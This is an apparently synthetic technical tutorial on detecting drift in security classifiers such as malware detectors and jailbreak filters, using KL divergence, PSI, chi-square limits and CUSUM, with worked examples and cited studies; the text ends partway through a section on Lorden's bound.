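# Drift detection with KL divergence and replay-based continual learning in security classifiers

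## What is drift, and why do security classifiers lose accuracy after release?

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless ones. Malware detectors classify files and apps, intrusion detection systems classify network traffic, and jailbreak filters classify prompts to catch those that try to make a language model ignore its safety rules. Most of these models lose accuracy after release because the software, users and attackers around them keep changing. This change is called drift. Operators deal with it in two steps. Drift detection compares recent inputs with a stored sample of normal ones, often using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Continual learning then updates the classifier on new data without retraining it from scratch. Each update can include examples from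 a replay buffer, a limited store of old labelled data, so that the model still recognises older attacks.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A classifier works on features, which are measurements of the input. For Windows files, a common choice is the EMBER feature set, which covers a file's header fields, sections, imported and exported functions, and byte and string statistics. The model turns these numbers into a single score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system blocks the file or raises an alert. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that score above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that score below it. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

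Attacks are rare in most streams, so even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false. If 1,000 of a million files are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 malicious files and 9,990 benign ones, so fewer than one alert in eleven is real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 999 benign files, and about half of the alerts are real. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Trident* when they gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro logs of what 1,000 files did in a test environment. It recognised 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign files, a rate they judged too high for practical use.

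Human reviewers cannot check every app that a classifier flags. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates of up to 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day and 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. At that volume, a 1% false positive rate would flag enough harmless apps to fill all 80 reviews.

### What can change

Write X for the features of an input and Y for its correct label, attack or benign. The classifier meets pairs from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

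$$P(X, Y) = P(X) \cdot P(Y \mid X)$$

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Input shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. For example, when a new Android version adds APIs and developers adopt them, new apps have combinations of features that were not in the training data, though each app is as harmless or harmful as it would have been before.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct label for a given input changes. For example, suppose nearly all apps that use Android's accessibility service and draw over other apps are aids for disabled users, and then banking trojans start doing both. The features stay the same, but the correct label changes. *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation* (Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva, 2025) also distinguishes concept drift from input shift in network traffic, and calls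 the latter "feature drift". Most malware papers use "concept drift" for every kind of drift.

A change in how often attacks occur changes P(Y), the share of attacks, and can change both P(X), the distribution of features, and P(Y|X), the probability of an attack given those features. Suppose 20% of malware and 0.5% of benign apps show a pattern of features. If 10% of all apps are malware, an app with the pattern is malware with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0045), or 82%. If malware falls to 1% of apps and the pattern stays as common within each class, that probability drops to 29%.

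### Who causes it

Ordinary developers cause much of the drift. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared Android apps from 2013 with later ones, up to 2025, feature by feature and separately for malware and benign apps. The benign apps had changed more than the malware, most of all in their function-call graphs, probably because of new programming interfaces and frameworks. In networks, the equivalent is a change in working habits, protocols or devices, which Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues link to both false alarms and missed attacks.

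New malware families (groups of samples with shared behaviour) also appear over time. In the data of Kamol and colleagues, the family dnotua grew from 5 samples in 2014 to 5,053 in 2018, then fell to 451 in 2019. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured how such turnover affects a detector on BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows files from 2019 and 2020. In the eleven months after the detector's three-month training period, families absent from its training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70–96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97–99% of the malware from known families.

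Some attackers also change their code to evade detectors. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research on malware developers who upload drafts to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which scans each file with many antivirus engines. The developers use the results to rewrite their code until no engine flags it.

A falling detection rate is not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. One detector fell from 87% detection in 2021 to 39% in 2023, while another stayed above 97% throughout. The first detector's models had learned to treat high-entropy (random-looking) patterns as a sign of malice, and attackers then moved away from those patterns. That shift may have been evasion, but growing concealment cannot fully explain the decline, because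 the share of malicious packages with any evasion technique fell from 37.8% in 2011–2020 to 22.1% in 2024–2025.

The pressure from attackers is likely to grow. Microsoft reported in 2025 that it was blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day. Saul and colleagues cite this figure and expect malware campaigns to become larger and more sophisticated as attackers gain AI tools that can automate attacks. The variants a classifier has to detect would then probably change faster.

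### How fast a malware detector decays

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tracked Android malware detectors over the longest period. They collected 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 for lack of data. They labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did, and dropped apps flagged by one to three. From each app they extracted permissions, declared components, sensitive function calls and embedded network addresses, which gave 4,561 yes-or-no features after they removed those that hardly varied. They trained four standard models on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each of those years as a baseline test, and ran the models on all later apps without retraining.

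The results below are for LightGBM, which did best on the baseline. It is a model built from many small decision trees. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught).

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
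| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell while the detector missed more and more malware. Haque and colleagues attribute this to steadier behaviour among benign apps, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that benign apps drift more than malware. More likely, the model had learned features typical of 2013–2014 malware and gave a low score to any app without them, however unfamiliar the app was.

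Haque and colleagues describe an uneven decay, with a sharp drop from 2016 to 2017, a partial recovery in 2019–2022 and another fall from 2023 to 2024. The size of the first drop is not visible in the 2016–2017 average. The standard deviation across those two years is 28 points, which implies that F1 fell from roughly 88% in 2016 to roughly 31% in 2017, while missed malware rose from about 20% to about 81%.

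Kamol and colleagues' counts of malware families from the same app archive suggest a reason. Four families (dowgin, kuguo, gappusin and adwo) supplied almost half of the malware in 2013, 44 samples in all of 2017, and more than 2,700 in 2019. So the detector may have recovered partly because old malware came back. The only evidence for this is that the timing matches, but it is a reason not to treat a recovery as a sign that the model generalises.

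The results for the last two years deserve little weight because the dataset holds only 794 malware samples for 2024 and 23 for 2025, alongside more than 44,000 benign apps in each year. With a false positive rate of 1.3%, a detector that caught all 23 samples from 2025 would still raise about 580 false alarms, giving an F1 of about 7%. Part of the drop in F1 in the last years therefore comes from the scarcity of malware. The missed-malware column is more reliable, though its 2025 figure is also noisy because it is based on only 23 samples.

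Windows detectors seem to degrade more slowly, at least over a year or two. On BODMAS, Saul and colleagues saw the F1 of a model with static features (those available without running the file) fall from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a fall from 0.948 to 0.905 for an EMBER model between mid-2023 and the second half of 2024. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) followed five detector variants at a fixed threshold for nine months and found no significant trend in any of them.

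A threshold can stop giving the intended false positive rate while the model still ranks files well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a test on BODMAS in which the AUC (the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one) never fell below 0.9986 in eleven months. But a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, so analysts would have faced several times the expected number of false alarms.

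### Why a random split hides the decay

Published accuracy figures are often much higher than these because the usual test splits the data at random. A researcher might train on 90% of the samples and test on the rest, so both sets cover the same months and include variants of almost every family. A released detector must also classify families that first appear after it was trained.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the error on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. DREBIN, a linear classifier on static features, had an F1 of 0.91 under ten-fold cross-validation, which amounts to a repeated random split. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, its F1 was 0.58. In the same comparison, the F1 of MaMaDroid, which models how functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

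Pendlebury and colleagues set two conditions for a fair test besides time order. Malware and benign apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they take to be 10%. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when tested in time order. The Android data of Haque and colleagues is also above that 10%, at 37% malware overall. The same error rates would give a lower F1 at 10%.

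To compare detectors by one number, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). Divide the test period into N slots, such as months, and let f(k) be the detector's score, for instance its F1, in slot k. Then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f(k) + f(k+1)}{2}$$

A detector with F1 values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three slots has an AUT of 0.7, and a perfect one has an AUT of 1. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that a slot with few samples counts as much as one with many, so they weight each period's F1 by its number of samples. This doesn't correct for an imbalance between malware and benign samples within a period. The 2025 slice of the Android data has only 23 malware samples, but it would still carry about half the weight of an average year because it has so many benign apps.

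Ponte and colleagues used this weighted measure to compare 30 Windows detectors they had trained on files from 2017 or earlier. The best, decision trees on EMBER features, had an F1 of 0.99 on a random test split and 0.78 over 2019–2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, also had 0.99 on the random split, but 0.52 over 2019–2022. The random split therefore gave no sign that one detector would do better than the other on later files. The later files came from a different collection, so some of each drop reflects the change of source rather than the passage of time.

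### The upkeep loop

A detector needs repeated monitoring and updating to stay useful. Monitoring software compares a recent sample of inputs (the current window) with a stored sample that represents normal conditions (the reference window), and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Analysts then label some of the new inputs, because a shift in inputs doesn't prove that the classifier has got worse. Engineers update the model on those labels together with older examples, since training on new data alone leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model could do before. They test the updated model on recent inputs and old attacks, reset its threshold, release it and resume monitoring. A jailbreak filter needs the same maintenance, since a fixed one becomes less accurate as people write new kinds of prompt. Operators can retrain on a schedule or only after an alarm. Berruz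 Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two policies on malware data and found that retraining after an alarm came close to regular retraining in accuracy, with fewer models to retrain. Both policies still require testing before release, because classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining, as the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) reports.

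## How is KL divergence measured on live data, and what counts as a large value?

Monitoring software needs a number for how far the current window lies from the reference window, and KL divergence is a common choice. Suppose the software sorts inputs into B bins, and let p_i and q_i be the shares of inputs that fall in bin i under two histograms P and Q. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

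KL(P‖Q) is the log ratio of P's share to Q's share in each histogram bin, averaged over inputs drawn from P. It equals zero only when the histograms are identical, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If inputs come from P, each one adds on average KL(P‖Q) nats of evidence that they come from P rather than Q.

### From live inputs to a histogram

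The operator first has to decide what to monitor. Raw features give the most informative alarms because an analyst can see which permission or packet field changed, but there are many of them. If each of the 4,561 Android features that Haque and colleagues extracted had an alarm at the 5% level, about 228 would trigger alarms in every window even without drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program that sorts each feature's values into 30 bins and flags the feature when the divergence exceeds 0.10.

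A classifier's scores fit into a single histogram and directly affect its alerts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors the scores of four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. But a new attack that the classifier scores as harmless barely changes the histogram. Some monitors use the model's predictions instead. *RDumb++* (2026), a method for image recognition, compares the predicted class probabilities with a running reference and declares drift when the divergence is too many standard deviations from its recent average. Embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses internally to represent an input, keep much more information about that input, but in Leong's four classifiers they have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a histogram.

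The bins should come from the reference window and then stay fixed. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the documentation for the statistics package Minitab, describes the usual method of cutting the baseline data into about ten bins that each hold roughly 10% of it, then counting later data in the same bins. The program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead spreads equal-width bins over the combined range of both samples, which is risky. If a feature normally lies between 0 and 1 and a single new input has the value 30, each bin becomes one unit wide. All the other inputs then land in the first bin, so the bin counts don't show any change between 0 and 1.

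Ten equal-frequency bins can hide changes that matter in security. If the share of inputs scoring above the alert threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, analysts get twice as many alerts, but the top bin grows only from 10% to 10.1%. Placing a bin edge at the threshold makes the change visible.

The reference window also has to contain the normal mix of traffic. Leong calibrated a score monitor on benign prompts and measured a false alarm rate of 4.3%. The rate rose to 23.4% on benign traffic from five kinds of sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats.

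### A worked example

The table covers an example classifier whose scores fall into four bins. It gives each bin's share of inputs and its contribution to the divergence in each direction.

| Score bin | Reference | Current | Term in KL(current‖reference) | Term in KL(reference‖current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.092 | 0.108 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.034 | −0.026 |
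| Highest | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.105 | −0.044 |
| Sum | | | 0.047 | 0.038 |

The share of inputs in the highest bin has more than doubled, and the divergence is 0.047 nats. Whether that is large depends on the number of inputs in the window, because two samples from the same distribution almost never have the same histogram.

If nothing has changed and the operator treats the reference shares as exact, 2n × KL(current‖reference) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of inputs in the current window and B is the number of bins. With four bins, only 5% of unshifted windows exceed 7.81. A divergence of 0.047 gives a statistic of about 93 in a window of 1,000 inputs, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. In a window of 50 inputs it gives 4.7, and about a fifth of unshifted windows would give a value at least that large. The same divergence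 becomes significant at the 5% level at about 84 inputs.

The chi-square result assumes that inputs are independent, but in security traffic they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are network flows from 50 machines, each sending 20 identical flows. The window then holds only as much information as 50 independent inputs, so the statistic drops to 4.7 and is no longer evidence of drift. The 5% also applies to a single comparison, so a monitor that repeats the test every hour needs a stricter limit.

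A reference window is itself a sample, often a small one. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, work out the correction. With m inputs in the reference window, and still no drift,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

When both windows of the example hold 1,000 inputs, this halves the statistic from 93 to 47, still far above 7.81.

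The formula also shows why small samples exaggerate drift. A chi-square variable averages B − 1, so when the reference is known and the true divergence is zero, the estimated divergence averages (B − 1)/(2n). With four bins and 50 inputs, that average is 0.03, nearly two thirds of the 0.047 in the example. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the two-sample version by simulating 10,000 comparisons between identical distributions, with ten bins and 500 inputs on each side. The KL divergence averaged 0.0091, against a predicted 0.0090.

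An operator can subtract the expected bias, but only roughly. The Miller-Madow correction for entropy estimates uses the same quantity, with the number of nonempty bins in place of B. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) objects that this correction is identical for any two samples with the same number of nonempty bins, however unevenly the inputs are spread over them. The paper instead uses a refined version that depends on the count in each bin.

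### Direction and empty bins

The two directions of KL divergence were close in the example, but they can differ greatly when an attack is new. Suppose 0.1% of current traffic falls in a region where the reference window has none. That region adds nothing to KL(reference‖current), because it is weighted by its share of reference traffic, which is zero. The divergence is only 0.001, and it comes entirely from the other inputs shrinking to 99.9% of traffic. KL(current‖reference) is infinite, because the formula divides by that zero share.

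To avoid infinite values, software usually adds a small constant to each bin, which then determines the result. If the empty region gets a reference share of one in 10,000, KL(current‖reference) is 0.0014. With a share of one in 100 million, it is 0.0105. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses a less arbitrary rule, which adds a constant c to each reference count before dividing by the total. With c = 0.5 and 10,000 reference inputs, the empty region gets a share of about one in 20,000 and the divergence is 0.002. Under this rule, the reference share of an empty bin shrinks as the reference window grows. This is an advantage because finding no examples among 10,000 inputs is better evidence of rarity than finding none among 100.

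Published monitors compute KL divergence in different directions. *RDumb++* puts the current distribution first, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) put the training data first. The last paper's intrusion detector for industrial controllers sorts each peer's traffic measurements, such as packet sizes, into a few fixed bins and uses KL(baseline‖current) as one of its input features.

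KL(reference‖current) rises sharply when normal behaviour vanishes but only slightly when something new appears. With the cut-off of 0.10 and empty bins smoothed to a share of one in 100 million, an entirely new kind of input would have to reach 9.5% of traffic to raise an alarm. The disappearance of a bin that held 1% of traffic gives 0.13, enough to raise one immediately, yet such a bin will be empty by chance in 13% of windows of 200 inputs. With KL(current‖reference), the new kind of input raises an alarm at about 0.8% of traffic. This direction is therefore better for detecting new attacks, though its exact value for a rare attack means little.

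A simple count may work better in that case. Suppose both windows hold 10,000 inputs, and ten current inputs fall in a region that is empty in the reference. If the region were equally common in both periods, the chance that all ten would land in the current window is one in 1,024. This is strong evidence that the region has become more common, even though the change leaves all the divergences discussed above well under 0.10.

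### PSI and its cut-offs

Many monitoring tools report the population stability index, or PSI, which comes from credit scoring. Banks use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whose data they built a model. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The second form follows from multiplying out the bracket and inverting the ratio in the second term. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, point out that this is the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure already known in statistics. PSI therefore needs no choice of direction, but like KL divergence it can be infinite, which happens when any bin is empty in just one of the two windows.

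In the worked example, PSI is 0.085. Unlike the terms of a KL divergence, the terms of PSI are never negative, so an analyst can see where the change is. Here the highest bin accounts for 72% of the total.

How that 0.085 is classified depends on which published PSI cut-offs are used. Sudjianto and Burakov treat values below 0.02 as stable, 0.02 to 0.10 as moderate drift and anything higher as a reason to recalibrate, so 0.085 is moderate drift. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the limits at 0.1 and 0.2, which makes the same value a very slight change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the most common pair, 0.1 and 0.25, to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis and finds no link to any defined size of shift or to sampling error.

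They then simulated a million windows at each of several sizes, with equal reference shares in all bins. The table shows how often PSI reached 0.25 with ten bins, first with no shift and then with a true PSI of 0.1. The second column gives the 5% critical value from the chi-square approximation, which is 16.92/n for PSI with a known reference.

| Inputs in window | 5% critical PSI | PSI ≥ 0.25, no shift | PSI ≥ 0.25, true PSI 0.1 |
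|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.085 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.034 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

At 50 inputs, almost a quarter of unshifted windows would trigger a rebuild of the model. At 500 inputs, the cut-off nearly always misses a real shift. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure to detect, which is slightly unfair because the true PSI is 0.1 and an accurate estimate should also fall below the 0.25 cut-off. The false alarms in small windows are a clearer fault, and they depend on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the rate at 50 inputs falls from 23.6% to 2.3%.

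A small current window can produce large values by chance, even when the reference window is large. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Information Value (IV)* (Rojas, Alvarez and Rojas, 2023) used the same formula to compare two classes of data and tested a fixed cut-off of 0.1. When one class was far smaller than the other, nearly 40% of comparisons between identical distributions exceeded the cut-off. The chi-square formula gives about the same figure, 38%, for ten bins with 3,000 inputs in one window and 100 in the other.

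Rojas and colleagues, like Sudjianto and Burakov, propose replacing fixed cut-offs with a test that divides PSI by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This doesn't work as a test for drift because PSI can't be negative, so it can't vary symmetrically around zero, and the variance in their formulas shrinks to zero as the two distributions become equal. The correct limit in that case is a chi-square distribution.

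### Choosing the window and the number of bins

Karasan and Hekimoğlu measured how often KL divergence, PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a smoothed relative of KL) detect a modest change when used with 5% chi-square limits. They drew pairs of samples from normal distributions. In some pairs, both samples came from the same distribution, and in others the means of the two distributions were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Each cell gives the share of same-distribution pairs flagged, then the share of shifted pairs.

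| Inputs in each sample | PSI | KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.6%, 32% | 6.1%, 32% | 4.3%, 27% |
| 400 | 4.4%, 57% | 4.0%, 57% | 3.4%, 55% |
| 1,000 | 4.1%, 96% | 3.7%, 97% | 3.8%, 97% |

The choice among the three matters much less than the size of the window. Karasan and Hekimoğlu say Jensen-Shannon controls false alarms best, but their figures show that it is stricter without being better calibrated, since PSI's false-alarm rate is at least as close to the intended 5% in all three rows. They advise at least 400 inputs on each side, ten to twenty bins and at least five expected inputs per bin. One of their examples gives a critical PSI of 0.0991 for ten bins and 1,000 borrowers, but their formula, which is more reliable, gives 0.034.

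The rule of five inputs per bin is rough. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) computed the exact distribution of Pearson's chi-square statistic, a close relative of 2n × KL, for histograms with equal shares. With five or more bins, fewer than five inputs per bin were enough for a good approximation, but with two bins the error first fell below the chosen limit at 1,591 inputs. Yes-or-no features, which are common in Android malware detectors, have two bins, so an exact binomial test suits them better.

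For any other histogram, simulation avoids the approximation. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to draw many random windows from the reference shares, each the same size as the live window, compute the divergence for each, and set the threshold at the divergence that only 5% of the simulated windows exceed. This works for KL in either direction and with any smoothing rule, as long as the simulation includes the smoothing. In the worked example, simulation would be the safer choice at 50 inputs, where the expected count in the highest bin is only 2.5.

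Extra bins reduce the test's power when the change is confined to one part of the distribution. In the earlier example, alerts double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic in a window of 10,000 inputs. With two bins, above and below the threshold, n × PSI is 6.9 and the 5% limit is 3.84, so the test detects the change. If the operator keeps the ten original bins and only adds an edge at the threshold, the limit rises to 18.3 and noise in the other bins hides the same change.

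In large windows, by contrast, significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a two-valued attribute that moves from an even split to 50.5% against 49.5% in a sample of 100,000. A significance test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though hardly anyone would act on such a change. The PSI is 0.0001, a thousandth of the usual lower cut-off. A busy network produces 100,000 flows quickly, so a limit based only on significance would raise alarms over such changes.

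Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin has moved by more than a tolerance δ. They use Pearson's statistic,

$$Q_n = n\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

where q is the reference, and compare it with the values that would arise if every bin had moved by as much as the tolerance allows. In the worked example, with 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of two percentage points per bin, Q_n is 121 and the 5% limit is about 33. The shift is therefore larger than the operator has agreed to ignore.

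Their recommended tolerance, δ, partly undoes this advantage because they tie it to the sampling error, so it shrinks from four percentage points in a window of 50 with five bins to 0.15 points in a window of 10,000 with twenty. A security team would do better to set a fixed δ based on its consequences, such as how many extra alerts its analysts can handle.

### Many features at once

Separate histograms for each feature miss changes in how features combine. Suppose 10% of apps use Android's accessibility service and 10% draw over other apps, independently, so 1% do both. Later, 10% of apps do both and the rest do neither. The divergence for each feature alone is zero, but KL(current‖reference) over the four combinations is 0.33.

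As features are added, a joint histogram soon has too little data per cell. Six features with ten bins each make a million cells. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that, when there are many categories, the best possible estimator with n samples performs about as well as the simple histogram method with n ln n samples. For 10,000 inputs, that is like having about nine times as much data, which is useful but still far too little for a million cells.

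Nearest-neighbour estimators do without bins. For each current input i, let ρ_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other current inputs, and ν_i the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference window. With d features,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\ln\frac{m}{n-1}$$

If reference neighbours are much farther away than current ones, inputs of that kind have become more common and the estimate rises. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) finds that, for data with sharp limits, most of the bias comes from the boundary, where the estimator misjudges the density. In security data, malware campaigns produce many files with identical features. These duplicates make ρ_i zero and the estimate infinite unless the operator removes them or increases k.

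The choice of k matters even for clean data. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tested a version of the estimator in which the second distribution is known exactly. In four dimensions, setting k to the square root of the sample size gave the most reliable results. According to the same paper, the data needed for such estimates generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which rules out raw embeddings.

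Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish current inputs from reference inputs. After a correction for unequal sample sizes, the classifier's odds that an input x is current estimate the ratio p(x)/q(x), and the average log ratio over current inputs estimates KL(current‖reference). *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the classifier's AUC. It trains a random forest for each malware family to separate the previous window from the current one. An AUC near 0.5 means that the forest separates the two windows no better than chance.

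With many dimensions, such a classifier can separate any two small samples, including two from the same source. Leong used logistic regression to estimate density ratios from embeddings, in order to reweight old calibration data after an alarm. For three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated the two periods perfectly, and the ratios became useless. Overfitting was part of the reason. As a control without any shift, Leong randomly split benign embeddings with 768 dimensions into groups of 300 and 200. The regression reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUC on held-out data was 0.53, close to guessing. A divergence computed from the training data would have been large even though there was no shift.

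The ratios became informative again when Leong compressed the embeddings of two large classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. At 128 dimensions, both failed as before. The random forest's AUC is a fair measure only on inputs that the forest did not train on.

### Other ways to compare two windows

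The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each histogram with the average M of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

M has no empty bin where either histogram has data, so JS divergence needs no smoothing and is always finite, at most ln 2 (about 0.69). Sudjianto and Burakov still prefer PSI for monitoring because it reacts more strongly to shifts. For small changes, JS is about an eighth of PSI, and in the worked example JS is 0.010. A cut-off of 0.1 copied from PSI would almost never raise an alarm.

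The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it needs no bins for continuous scores. Leong uses it as the main monitor because it is lightweight and well understood. In the worked example the gap is 0.10. For continuous data with a known reference, the 5% limit is about 0.04 at 1,000 inputs and 0.19 at 50, so the gap exceeds only the first limit, which matches the KL results. On binned data the correct limit depends on the reference shares, as Potgieter and colleagues note. For unordered categories such as file types, the cumulative distribution has no natural meaning. The study of malware families also uses the Wasserstein distance, the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL on a histogram, it accounts for how far values move.

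Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) suits embeddings better. It measures the similarity of pairs of inputs with a function called a kernel. It adds the average similarity within each window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the windows. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy between the underlying distributions is zero only if they are equal, and MMD does not require estimating their densities. Leong obtains the alarm limit by shuffling reference embeddings 1,000 times. MMD takes a lot of computation for large windows, and Becker and colleagues warn that a badly chosen kernel width can hide real differences or exaggerate trivial ones. Leong sets the width once, during calibration, so that it cannot adapt to the shift the monitor is meant to detect.

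## How soon can a shift be detected without too many false alarms?

A chi-square limit at the 5% level keeps false alarms rare in a single comparison, but monitoring software repeats the comparison for as long as the classifier runs. If it tests one independent window a day and nothing changes, it raises a false alarm every 20 days on average. The chance of a year without one is 0.95^365, less than one in 100 million. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, traces the problem to classical tests' assumption that the sample size is fixed before any data are seen.

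Fixed cut-offs also raise many false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches of census records from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. PSI with a cut-off of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. Sampling noise explains only part of this. With batches of 100, the chi-square approximation predicts alarms on about 7 days, even if any of the 14 features could trigger one. The software's treatment of empty bins may account for some of the rest.

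### Average run length

Sequential monitoring replaces the significance level with the average run length (ARL), the mean number of events before a false alarm when nothing changes. The operator chooses a minimum ARL, γ. If windows are independent and each is tested at level α, the ARL is 1/α windows. An hourly test therefore needs a level of about 0.011% to average one false alarm a year.

A monitor that averages one false alarm a year can still raise one early. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. A monitor with an average run length (ARL) of one year therefore has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in its first month and a 63% chance in its first year.

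### The CUSUM rule

Testing separate windows wastes evidence, because each new window starts from nothing. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence forward. The operator specifies a distribution f₀ for normal conditions and f₁ for the shift to be detected. For each event the software adds the log-likelihood ratio to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it has become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

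$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Before the shift, the log ratio averages −KL(before‖after), so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, it averages +KL(after‖before), so the sum climbs. Without the reset to zero, the sum would become very negative over a long period without a shift, and later evidence would first have to cancel that total.

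Suppose a jailbreak filter normally flags 0.5% of prompts and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1%. Each flagged prompt adds ln(0.01/0.005), or 0.693, to the running sum, and each unflagged one subtracts 0.00504. After one flagged prompt raises the sum from zero, it takes about 138 unflagged prompts in a row to bring it back down. If a second flagged prompt arrives after 60 unflagged ones, the sum reaches 1.08. Flagged prompts normally come 200 apart on average, too rarely for the sum to keep growing. If the rate rises to 1%, they come 100 apart on average, and the sum gains about 0.19 per hundred prompts.

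### Lorden's bound

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed how short the delay can be for a given ARL. He measured the worst-case mean delay, which assumes the least favourable moment for the shift and the least favourable data before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a shift that begins when the sum is at zero. If the ARL must be at least γ, then for very large γ the shortest possible worst-case mean delay is

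$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})}$$

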